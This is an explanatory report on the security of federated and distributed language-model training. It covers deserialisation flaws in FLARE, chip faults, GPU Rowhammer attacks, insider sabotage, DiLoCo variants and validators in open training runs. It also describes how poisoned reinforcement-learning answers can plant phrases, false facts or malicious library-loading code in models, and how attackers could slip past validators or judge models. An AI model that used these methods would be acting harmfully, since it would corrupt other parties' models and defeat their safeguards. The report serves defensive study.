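An honest hospital or company can send a false update without knowing it. An intruder may have taken over its software, a chip may have miscalculated, another user of a rented graphics processor may have altered its memory, or an employee may have changed the training code. If this happens at a single client, that client is Byzantine, and robust aggregation can limit the harm. Robust aggregation cannot help if the fault is in the server, or if every client runs the same faulty code and the false updates therefore agree with one another.

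### Messages that run code

Before a client sends an object such as a list of parameters, its software has to turn the object into bytes (serialisation), from which the recipient rebuilds it. Python's usual tool for this, pickle, allows the bytes to name functions that the recipient's computer will call while rebuilding the object. An attacker can therefore write a message that runs a program as soon as the server opens it. Robust aggregation can't prevent this, because the server has to open an update before comparing it with the others.

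NVIDIA FLARE, a framework for federated learning between organisations, used pickle until 2022. Vulners' *GHSA-6QV6-Q77G-7QM6* advisory rated this flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker didn't need an account to exploit it. NVIDIA replaced pickle with its own serialiser, FOBS, which builds on a format limited to simple types such as numbers, text and lists. FOBS is less convenient for developers because they have to register conversion code for many other types of object, according to NVIDIA's *Message Serialization*.

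FOBS had a similar flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates it 8.8 and covers all versions before 2.7.2. The FLARE developer nvidianz described the cause in *Fix FOBS deserialization RCE via type_name whitelist*, a proposed correction for what appears to be the same flaw. FOBS checked which conversion code a message specified, but not which class of object the server would build. A registered participant could name any Python class, including one that starts other programs, and take over the server. The correction adds a list of permitted classes, which developers can extend.

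The flaw would have let one client do anything the server could, including switch off robust aggregation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw the next day and recorded no exploitation.

FLARE version 2.7.2 fixed three flaws, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24178* describes one that let an attacker without an account bypass authorisation in FLARE's Dashboard, a website for registering users and sites. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) describes another that could expose files outside the permitted folders.

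Other frameworks have had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) records that vantage6 used pickle by default before version 4.0.0. In April 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) reported that attackers could remotely exploit unsafe deserialisation in FedML up to version 0.8.9, and that the vendor had not responded. Later that month, the software security company Snyk listed no fixed version in *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting fedml package*. None of these records reports an attack on a working federation, so they do not show how often attackers exploit these flaws.

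### Certificates and job approval

A federation can reduce these risks by limiting who may send messages. In FLARE, the organiser gives each participant a signed startup kit with a digital certificate, which the client uses to identify itself and encrypt its connection to the server. NVIDIA sets the certificates to expire within 360 days. However, certificates would not have stopped the FOBS attack, because a registered participant or someone who had stolen a participant's kit could have carried it out.

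Clients also need protection from the code they receive. NVIDIA's *Identity Security* points out that researchers can bring their own programs to a study, even if every member trusts FLARE. Such a program runs on a hospital's machines, where it could alter the update or copy patient records. FLARE therefore lets each site decide which jobs it accepts, and the central server can't override that decision. NVIDIA also offers a log of users' commands and a check for unsafe components before a job starts. The main drawback is the staff time required, since somebody at each hospital has to write the rules and read any unfamiliar code.

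Flower, another widely applicable framework, leaves more of this to its users. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) found that it offers encrypted connections, client authentication and secure aggregation, but no local approval for the use of clinical data. Audit logs are available only in the enterprise version.

NVIDIA signs the software containers in its public catalogue, so customers can verify with little computation that nobody has changed them since signing. However, a valid signature does not mean that the code is safe. A signed copy of FLARE 2.7.1 would still contain the FOBS flaw.

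### Chips that return wrong numbers

A defective chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The defect may appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load, so a machine can pass its tests and fail later. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 graphics processors. That is one every nine days, or about one per 400 processor-years. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both companies could count only the events they noticed.

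To measure how faulty hardware affects a model, Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. Healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

On the worst machine, about 3 per cent of the numbers from one type of calculation were wrong, while three machines made no errors in the same test. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small, but there were so few of them that the gradient as a whole changed little. The largest error in the gradient was 5.1 per cent of the correct gradient's length.

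A robust rule would be unlikely to filter out an error of this size, because it could turn an update of 1.00 into 1.05, which is well within the honest range of 0.9 to 1.2 in the earlier examples. Averaging over many machines would also dilute the error. Each of the 15 machines trained a whole model alone, so the effects look larger than they would in a big cluster.

Small errors can still add up. The faulty machines' models drifted away from the correct parameters during training from scratch, although their loss stayed almost the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model to answer questions, the loss jumped on several machines and usually recovered. On one machine it jumped near the end, and the resulting model answered none of the test questions correctly, compared with 90.8 per cent for the healthy machine's model. Most of the other fine-tuned models did about as well as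 the healthy machine's model, and their answers differed from its answers no more than those of a model trained on the same data in another order.

#### Checksums and repeated calculations

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating all of it. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying this pair by B gives 62 and 72. The columns of AB must have the same sums. If a chip returns 45 instead of 43, the first column adds up to 64 and reveals the error. For large matrices, the check takes far less work than the multiplication itself.

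Ma, Pei and colleagues found that this method did not reliably detect real faults. One likely reason is that rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a working chip, so the check has to tolerate small differences and therefore misses small faults. The researchers concluded that repeating calculations may be the best option.

Repeating every calculation would double the computation. The researchers suggest adding one spare group of machines to repeat a different group's work at each step. In a run with 100 groups, this adds about 1 per cent to the computation and checks each group once every 100 steps. A group that makes an error in one step out of 50 would run for about 5,000 steps, on average, before a check coincided with an error. Checking more often can hide the fault. One machine erred at every step when the researchers compared only its gradients, but very rarely when they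 stopped to compare each part of the calculation, probably because the pauses reduced the load.

Methods that need less computation look only for harmful errors. One, described in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026), looks for suspicious changes to the model and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. Altenbernd and Wiesner simulated faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and some of the faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the calculation. A single invalid number in one update makes the plain average of all updates invalid too, although a server can easily check for this.

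Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors in a model's forward pass do lasting damage mainly when they occur in the calculations that decide which words the model relates to each other. Their method repeats only those calculations and monitors or rescales others. With it, training stayed close to normal and took 1.65 to 6.76 per cent longer. The tests used two models with about a billion parameters or fewer and artificial faults, which may differ from those of defective chips.

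All these checks have to take place inside the client's data centre. The server can't repeat a hospital's training without the hospital's data, so it has to rely on each client to find its own faulty machines.

### Bit flips on shared graphics processors

An attacker can also cause memory errors deliberately. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly and very quickly makes charge leak from neighbouring rows, until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

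Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) were the first to flip bits in a victim's model in the memory of a separate graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000. The attacker and the victim take turns on the same card, as they can with some cloud services. The attacker finds a weak bit in its own memory, releases that memory so that the victim's model moves into it, and then flips the bit.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the 16-bit format that many models use, turning the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a small number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip reduced the accuracy of an image model from 80.3 to 0.02 per cent. This was the worst result from 50 attempts, each on a different parameter, but eight attempts were usually enough to ruin a model. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

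This experiment attacked models after training. If the same flip happened at one client during training, it could change one parameter of the client's update by about 655, which would distort the plain average but hardly affect the median. A flip in the global model on the server would reach every client, whatever the aggregation rule. Clients could detect it by comparing the model's checksum with one that the server computed before the flip.

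Later attacks gave the attacker much more control. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the tables that record which program may use which part of the card's memory. Their program could then read and write all of that memory. By changing one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library after it had loaded, they reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero. A checksum of the model's parameters and the signature on the library's file would both still match, because the attack changed neither. An attacker with this access could also write a carefully hidden false update instead of an enormous one.

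The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with the data so that it can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. On the A6000 it slows machine learning by 3 to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of the memory. GPUBreach attacked a card with error correction switched off, and the researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated error correction too. It produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, several sometimes fall in one block. Three wrong bits in a block can make the correction itself introduce an error, and when the card detects two, it keeps running for about 10 milliseconds. The attack used both weaknesses to take control of the host computer with error correction switched on. It could also crash the card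 about once an hour.

They found bit flips on four workstation cards, but none on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory, which is used in the server processors that train large models. The risk is therefore greater for a small client that rents time on a shared workstation card than for a large AI company. In *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance*, OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, passed on NVIDIA's advice to keep error correction on, restrict the card's access to the host's memory, watch for unusual errors and review who shares each card. Giving each client its own card prevents other customers from attacking it, but leaves the card idle between jobs.

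### The ByteDance intern

An employee may be able to disrupt training without exploiting a technical flaw. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that an intern it had dismissed in August had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. The company said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

Posts on Chinese social media had described a much larger attack, with more than 8,000 graphics processors affected and losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. Some posts also claimed that the intern had hidden code in a shared model file, and that the code would run when colleagues loaded the file. This would be the same weakness as in pickle messages, but ByteDance did not confirm the claim. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that the company was suing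 the former intern for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars.

The ByteDance case confirms that an insider has sabotaged training, though it did not involve federated learning, and the company published no technical account showing how the interference affected the models. A company can make such sabotage harder by requiring a second person to approve changes to shared code and by limiting who can overwrite model files. Both measures slow down research, where people change code many times a day. Signatures help only if the insider can't sign the altered code.

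### Matching the defence to the fault

| Fault | Robust aggregation | Redundant computation | Checksums | Signed code | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message takes over the server | No | Yes, if an independent machine repeats the aggregation | No | No, the genuine program has the flaw | Keeps out strangers, not registered clients |
| A client's chip miscalculates | Only large errors | Yes, if a healthy machine repeats the faulty step | Unreliable | No | No |
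| Another user flips bits at a client | Only large errors | Yes, on a separate card | Only in data that should not have changed | No, if the change comes after loading | Yes, by not sharing cards |
| An insider alters code at one client | Only large errors | Only if the second machine runs unaltered code | Yes, against an approved copy | Yes, unless the insider can sign | Reduces the risk |
| An insider alters code for all clients | No | Only if the second machine runs unaltered code | Yes, against an approved copy | Yes, unless the insider can sign | Reduces the risk |

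Repeating the server's work is much easier than repeating a client's, because combining updates takes little computation compared with training. For ten clients and a model with a billion parameters, a second machine has to receive and combine about 40 gigabytes of updates per round, at 4 bytes per parameter. Two data centres of one company could do this easily. Competing hospitals would have to let a second party see their updates, or verify the sum with cryptography.

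## Training one model across several data centres

Companies train one model in several data centres when no single site has enough electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and cite projections of at least 5 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues distinguish training coordinated by one company from decentralised training, in which outsiders contribute computers over the internet. Both use the same algorithms, but a company knows who runs each of its sites, while the organisers of a decentralised run may know nothing about the participants.

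Ordinary large-scale training averages gradients after every step, often several times a second, so it needs very fast connections. Methods for distant data centres build on federated averaging instead, because it needs far fewer exchanges.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to language models at Google DeepMind. Each client is a data centre or a group of machines with fast internal connections. It trains for H steps on its own share of the text and sends one update. The server averages the updates and then takes a momentum step, which also carries forward part of the changes from earlier rounds. If uₜ is the average update in round t, the server computes

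vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + uₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η(uₜ + μvₜ)

with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. With μ = 0 and η = 1, this is federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues call −uₜ the outer gradient, because the server treats it like a gradient although it sums up hundreds of local steps.

In DiLoCo's main experiment, eight clients trained a model with 150 million parameters for 64,000 steps each and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02. Training that exchanged gradients at every step, with the same amount of data and computation, reached 15.30, so DiLoCo did slightly better with 500 times less communication. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

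The momentum step prolongs the effect of a false update. Suppose an attacker shifts the average update by 1 in a single round. The model moves by 0.7 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.33 in that round, and by 7 in total if honest clients do not correct the error. About four fifths of the shift comes in later rounds, and excluding the attacker does not prevent that part unless the server also removes the false update from v. Momentum amplifies honest updates by the same factor, so it does not increase the attacker's share of the total.

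DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but every client still sends the whole model at once, so it briefly needs a fast connection. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads this traffic out by dividing the parameters into fragments and synchronising them at different steps. Clients continue training while a fragment is in transit. All clients still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken data centre can stop the rest.

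### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

In April 2026, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this dependence. The clients, which the team calls learners, train independently and exchange fragments with a central server, the syncer:

1. After every step, each client reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
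2. When a fragment is due, the server waits for reports from a minimum number of clients, the quorum. The default quorum is one, but the server usually allows a short grace period for others to report.
3. The server fetches the fragment from every client that has reported, combines the copies and takes a momentum step.
4. It sends the new fragment to the clients, which replace their own copies and carry on training.

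The experiments used 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. The server gives each client the weight

tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor gives more weight to clients that do more work, and the second gives more weight to clients that use larger batches, which produce less noisy gradients. If a client runs at half speed, its weight halves. If it loses half its chips but still takes the same number of steps, its weight falls to a quarter.

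For most parameters, the server averages the directions and lengths of the clients' updates separately, then gives the combined direction the average length. It does this because the team found that the updates were almost perpendicular to one another, and a plain average of eight perpendicular updates is only about a third as long as each of them.

To test the system's resilience, the team simulated chips that each failed about once a year. At that rate, with 2.4 million chips, one fails about every 13 seconds. The table shows useful time, the share of the available computing time that went into training.

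| Clients | 150,000 chips (%) | 1.2 million chips (%) | 2.4 million chips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stops for every failure | 72 | 27 | 18 |
| 1, continues without the failed chips | 88 | 58 | 40 |
| 2 | 94 | 70 | 54 |
| 8 | 98 | 88 | 80 |
| 16 | 99 | 93 | 86 |

Dividing training among more clients helps because a failure interrupts only the client where it happens. Model quality hardly changed. Under the failures expected with 1.2 million chips, a model with 5 billion parameters trained by eight clients averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests, compared with 69.7 per cent for ordinary training.

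The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight clients in four regions of the United States. Training was about as fast as with all the clients in one data centre, whereas exchanging gradients at every step was more than ten times slower. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because a company would reserve extra bandwidth for a large run and the team had not.

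### Why surviving failures is different from surviving lies

The team's simulations varied how often chips failed, how fast they ran, and how long repairs and reconfiguration took. These faults make a client slow or unresponsive, but a hostile client can send a false update on time, and the published algorithm does not check whether updates are correct. The analysis that follows is inferred from the algorithm, because its designers set out to handle failures rather than attacks.

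Suppose the five updates from earlier, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −20, have equal weights. If the fifth client crashes, the server gives it a weight of zero and the average is 1.05. If the client sends −20, the server counts it towards the quorum and includes its update, so the plain average would be −3.16. Google's method of combining updates gives 4.84, because four of the five updates are positive and the average length is 4.84. This step is in the right direction but more than four times as long as the 1.05 average without the fifth client. Using the median length would reduce the step to 1.1.

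An attacker can also exploit the weights, because the server relies on clients to report their own tokens and steps. In a group of eight equal clients, one that reports ten times its real number of tokens gets 100 times the weight of any other, or 93 per cent of the total. The same false report would give it 59 per cent under ordinary federated averaging, where weight is proportional to the number of examples. The server could reject reports that exceed what a site's chips can process, or weight clients equally and accept some loss of quality when their speeds differ.

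A quorum of one is also unsafe. If only one client reports in time, its fragment determines the whole update and the server has nothing to compare it with. In a test with chips of different speeds and no grace period, this happened more often than not. The grace period makes it less common, but an attacker who can delay other clients' messages could cause it deliberately. Any rule that compares updates needs at least three clients to tolerate one attacker, so a secure version would need a larger quorum and sometimes have to wait. In the same test, waiting for all eight clients reduced useful time from 100 to 84 per cent.

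A client that returns after a long failure copies its model and optimiser state from another client. A hostile client could supply false copies. The server's fragments would soon replace the false parameters, but the server does not send optimiser state, so errors in it could distort the returning client's training for longer.

One company usually owns all the sites, so its main concerns are intruders, insiders and chips that miscalculate without reporting an error. The system records the order of messages, the failures and the token counts, so that engineers can replay a run and get exactly the same result. The team built this for debugging and experiments, but it could also help a company investigate all three concerns. The company could repeat a suspect client's work on other machines and find the step where the results first differ.

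### Fewer and larger updates

In the original DiLoCo experiment, 8 clients each sent the server one update in each of 128 rounds, for a total of 1,024 updates. With an exchange at every step, the server would have received 512,000. The server has minutes to inspect each DiLoCo update, enough time to measure its effect on held-out text. Decoupled DiLoCo loses some of this advantage because fragments arrive at every step, each covering only part of the model.

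Each update also contains the result of hundreds of steps. Any limit on its length has to allow for that much genuine progress, so a false update that stays within the limit can do correspondingly more damage. Faults also have longer to grow. If an error grows by 1 per cent at every local step, it is 1.3 times as large after 24 steps but about 145 times as large after 500. Frequent averaging would have diluted the error before it grew that large, although a large error is easier to notice.

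Data centres that train a language model have an advantage over hospitals because they usually draw their text from the same collection. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that researchers typically treat the data as homogeneous across machines. The updates can still differ, because in a short round much of each update reflects which examples the client happened to draw. This may explain why the updates in Decoupled DiLoCo were almost perpendicular.

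If one of eight clients is hostile and the other seven send perpendicular updates of equal length, the variance of the honest updates is six times the squared length of their average. No aggregation rule can have a robustness coefficient below 1/6 with one attacker among eight, so even the best possible guarantee would allow an error as long as the honest average. An attacker could cancel a whole round's progress without violating that guarantee. With three hostile clients, the sum of the five honest updates is only √5, or about 2.2, times as long as one update. If the three attackers knew the direction of that sum, they could reverse it with updates no longer than the honest ones.

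Longer rounds should make this easier to defend against. Douillard and colleagues found that clients' updates became more alike as the number of local steps increased, probably because some of the random variation averaged out. But longer rounds also give faults more time to grow, so the best round length is a compromise between the two effects.

### Runs open to outsiders

An open training run can't rely on contracts or on control of the machines. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest language model that separate participants had trained from scratch over the internet as of March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. The table compares this run with two earlier ones that admitted only approved participants. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

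| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Protection against bad participants | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants only | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Tests of each participant's updates, limits on length | 67.1 |

Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 per cent in the same comparison.

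At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and each normally had eight or more NVIDIA B200 processors. In each round, they trained for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, then exchanged heavily compressed updates in about 70 seconds. A blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. On average, 24 participants submitted updates per round, and a program called a validator selected about 17 of them, with a maximum of 20.

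The validator applied several checks:

- It ran quick tests on every participant, for example to see whether their copy of the model was up to date.
- It measured how much a participant's update reduced the loss on small samples of text. To save time, it tested only some participants in each round and kept a ranking over many rounds.
- It compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the participant received a negative score.
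- It scaled updates relative to their median length, so that none could dominate the average.

The third check mainly defends against copying. Participants uploaded their updates to storage that everyone could read, so a cheat could submit somebody else's update and collect a reward without doing any training. There would be no particular reason to expect a copied update to help with the text assigned to the cheat.

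These checks worked well enough to train a good model with strangers, but they would be weaker against a patient attacker. As with Bant, which also scores updates by their effect on the loss, a backdoored update can pass if the test text does not contain the trigger. An attacker could also build up a good ranking before sending harmful updates. To control a fifth of a full round, the attacker would need four accepted participants with a total of 32 processors, which is expensive for an individual but not for a company or a government. The validator also has to be honest, since it decides whose updates count.

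### Checking work by repeating it

Repeating calculations can expose cheats as well as faulty chips, as long as participants use the same model, data and random numbers. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) combines these checks with centred clipping, which limits the damage an attacker can do before a check catches them. Participants commit to their results before they know whose work will be checked. Randomly chosen participants then repeat some of the calculations, and the group bans anyone caught cheating.

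The server must both check participants' work and limit what a single update can do. Suppose 20 participants contribute in each round and a spare group of machines repeats the work of one of them, chosen at random, which adds 5 per cent to the computation. A participant who cheats in every round has a 36 per cent chance of escaping detection for 20 rounds and a 5 per cent chance for 60. One who cheats only once escapes 95 per cent of the time, so the limit is needed to reduce the harm from that update.

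When data centres synchronise rarely, each check takes more computation. To verify one DiLoCo update, a checker may have to repeat 500 steps of a data centre's training. Different types of chip can round numbers differently, so the check has to allow for small differences.

### Attacks between parts of a model

In the runs described so far, every client holds the whole model. Pipeline parallelism instead splits a model that is too large for one participant into stages, each containing some of the layers. The first stage processes the text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. After the last stage has computed the loss, gradients travel back through the stages.

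Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) showed in *Position: Exploring the Robustness of Pipeline-Parallelism-Based Decentralized Training* that one hostile stage can prevent a language model from learning by reversing the signs of the values it passes on or adding noise to them. Honest later stages then process the false values and pass on the errors. Robust aggregation does not help when there is only one pipeline, because each stage receives a single set of values and has nothing to compare it with. Lu and colleagues proposed a method that detects every such attack within the same training step, but it duplicates the work, using about half of the available computers for checking.

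Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, published a cheaper defence in March 2026. It applies to systems in which several workers run copies of each stage. All messages pass through trusted verifiers, which keep a moving average of the activations and gradients at each stage. A verifier measures how far each new message is from the average in four ways, such as the share of values with the opposite sign. It flags a worker if

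|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

where Γ is the new distance and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the quartiles of recent honest distances. If these are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, the verifier flags distances of 1.3 or more and of 0.7 or less. It adjusts k to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1 per cent.

The verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is 100 times the threshold. It cancels one violation after 100 steps without a violation. When it flags a worker, it also alerts the verifiers at later stages so that they don't flag honest workers for processing false values.

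Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to 176 workers. The defence's F1 scores, which combine the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that were correct, were consistently above 90 per cent. Some weak attacks escaped detection but did little harm to training. The experiments covered only attacks that disrupt training, so the defence may not stop a backdoor, which might need only small changes to the values.

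The defence also depends on strong assumptions. The verifiers, the first and last stages, and most workers at every other stage must be honest. All workers must be honest during an initial period, while the verifiers learn what normal values look like. The organiser therefore needs many trusted machines from the start, and finding them is part of the problem the defence is meant to solve.

### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

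After training a language model on text, developers often improve it by having it solve problems and rewarding correct solutions. Participants can share this work by exchanging only the model's written answers, which takes very little bandwidth. Each participant scores all the answers and updates its own copy of the model, so participants exchange no parameter updates that an attacker could falsify.

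Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed that an attacker can poison the answers instead. They studied a common method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. An answer with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The method then makes every word of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose 6 of 12 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If three of them also contain an irrelevant phrase, the model learns the phrase along with the solution.

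An attacker who supplies all the answers to a question can also choose their rewards. If a share p of the answers are correct but poisoned and the rest are gibberish, the total push towards the poison is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This is greatest when p is one half, so the best strategy is to submit equal numbers of each, as Blagoev and colleagues also concluded.

In the main experiments, four participants trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one of them was hostile. The researchers tested two defences. The first checks whether the shared model ranks every token of an answer among its 50 most likely choices at that point. The second uses a separate language model with 14 billion parameters to judge each answer and cancel the reward if it finds anything wrong or irrelevant.

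| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest models, no defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost all answers after 40 updates | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Models learned it, then unlearned it after about 50 updates |
| Code that loads the attacker's library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it, according to the paper |
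| Needlessly long answers | More than doubled the length | Failed | Failed |

The result for code is uncertain. *Hail to the Thief*, a summary by Gensyn, the company where two of the researchers work, reports that they did not succeed in using the judge on programming tasks.

The judge also rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest solutions in a separate test, so the defence discards useful training data. When instructed to explain its reasoning, the judge accepted fewer than 4 per cent of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, compared with 86 per cent when it did not have to explain. Blagoev and colleagues did not test answers written to deceive the judge, an obvious next step for an attacker.

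If all participants use the same model, they could also agree in advance on the random numbers for each answer and make their calculations exactly reproducible. Anyone could then regenerate an answer and reject it if a single token differed. This should stop even the attack with long answers, in which the attacker generated 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. The attacker would have only one valid answer to submit for each question.

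## Training between organisations and how serious poisoning is in practice

Hospitals, banks and laboratories that train a model together usually know one another and are bound by contracts, unlike the participants in an open training run. Some researchers conclude that poisoning poses little danger to such federations, even though each member's update makes up a large share of the average.

### Laboratories, cancer centres and banks

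Three US national security laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, are training a shared language model on specialist data that they can't easily exchange. They had a prototype by December 2025, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). A memorandum of understanding between the executives of their computing programmes sets out how the laboratories manage data and transfer model parameters. The government office that funds the work wants to eventually train on classified data in this way.

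In *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), the laboratories use NVIDIA FLARE and plain federated averaging, with a server that appears to be at Sandia. Each laboratory opens its own encrypted connection to the server. The laboratories considered swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen member does the averaging, but it needed too much memory at the clients for larger models. Carlson mentions no robust aggregation. In one test, the laboratories continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers, split three ways. The eight rounds took 28 hours, which may include time spent waiting for computers.

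The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) has built a network of cancer centres. In 2026 it is funding four of them to fine-tune MedGemma, a medical language model, to match patients with clinical trials. The centres train and share only small sets of added parameters. NCI's *Federated Learning* states that the institute and the centres have been working on a member agreement, and that the network's bylaws are in progress.

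*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (2026) draws on the network's early experience to propose rules for academic hospitals. One hospital sets up the network and is responsible for the model. A committee with representatives from every site approves each project, and security officers vet anyone given an administrative role. Before training, the reviewers check whether the model memorises data and how well it resists simulated attacks, and they run similar checks on the finished model. The framework doesn't prescribe a robust aggregation rule. It describes a malicious insider at a hospital as unlikely and treats outside partners as a greater concern.

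For projects where both the data and the model are high-risk, the framework requires differential privacy, homomorphic encryption or both. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without reading them. In NVIDIA's tests, it made training take 20 per cent longer and made messages 15 times as large. Like secure aggregation, it keeps the server from comparing individual updates, so the projects with the strictest privacy protection could be the least protected against false updates.

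Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has tested a federated model for detecting fraud. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) sets out the plan. Swift manages the server, which runs in a trusted execution environment. Secure aggregation hides each bank's update, even from the approved code in that environment, which could otherwise have compared the updates. The plan mentions no check for false updates.

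Swift (2025) reported results from 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known fraud as models trained on one bank's data. Swift intended to add more participants before testing on real transactions, so these results provide little evidence about security in regular use.

In March 2026 the Cancer AI Alliance was testing eight projects on de-identified patient records from four cancer centres, according to Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre whose researchers take part. Dana-Farber, which has also joined, reports that the alliance has a unified technical, legal and governance structure.

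### The sceptical case of 2022

Many studies of poisoning assume that the attacker controls a large share of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) applies this assumption to Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25 per cent of the clients would control 250 million phones.

Phones would cost the attacker about 25 dollars each. The attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or compromise a popular app, but would still have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the keyboard app changed. Anyone with that much access could probably make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore considered it realistic for at most about 0.1 per cent of clients to poison their data and at most about 0.01 per cent to send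 false updates, which requires breaking into the device.

They simulated untargeted attacks at these rates. The table shows accuracy under the plain average. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, and Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack (%) | 0.1% of clients poison data (%) | 0.01% send false updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
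| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The main protection comes from the server choosing clients at random. The FEMNIST experiments had 34,000 clients, and the server picked 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01 per cent of clients are hostile, that is about three clients, and on average only about two of the 500 rounds include one of them.

Some caution is needed with these figures. Elsewhere, the paper puts the losses on FEMNIST at about 5 percentage points for poisoned data and 2 for false updates, rather than 2 and 10. For CIFAR-10, 0.01 per cent of the 1,000 clients would be a tenth of a client, so it is unclear what that result represents. The reported accuracy is also the highest the model reached in any round. The researchers acknowledge that under the plain average, a single false update can stop all further learning once the server picks a hostile client, so the reported accuracy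 may describe the model before the attack.

The results with simple defences are more convincing. When the server capped the length of updates, the loss stayed below 1 percentage point even with 1 per cent of clients hostile. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 per cent of clients sending false updates, the cap kept the loss below 5 points, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean prevented any loss. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also made data poisoning largely harmless. The study provides good evidence that simple defences are enough against untargeted attacks on a service with millions of phones, but it did not test backdoors.

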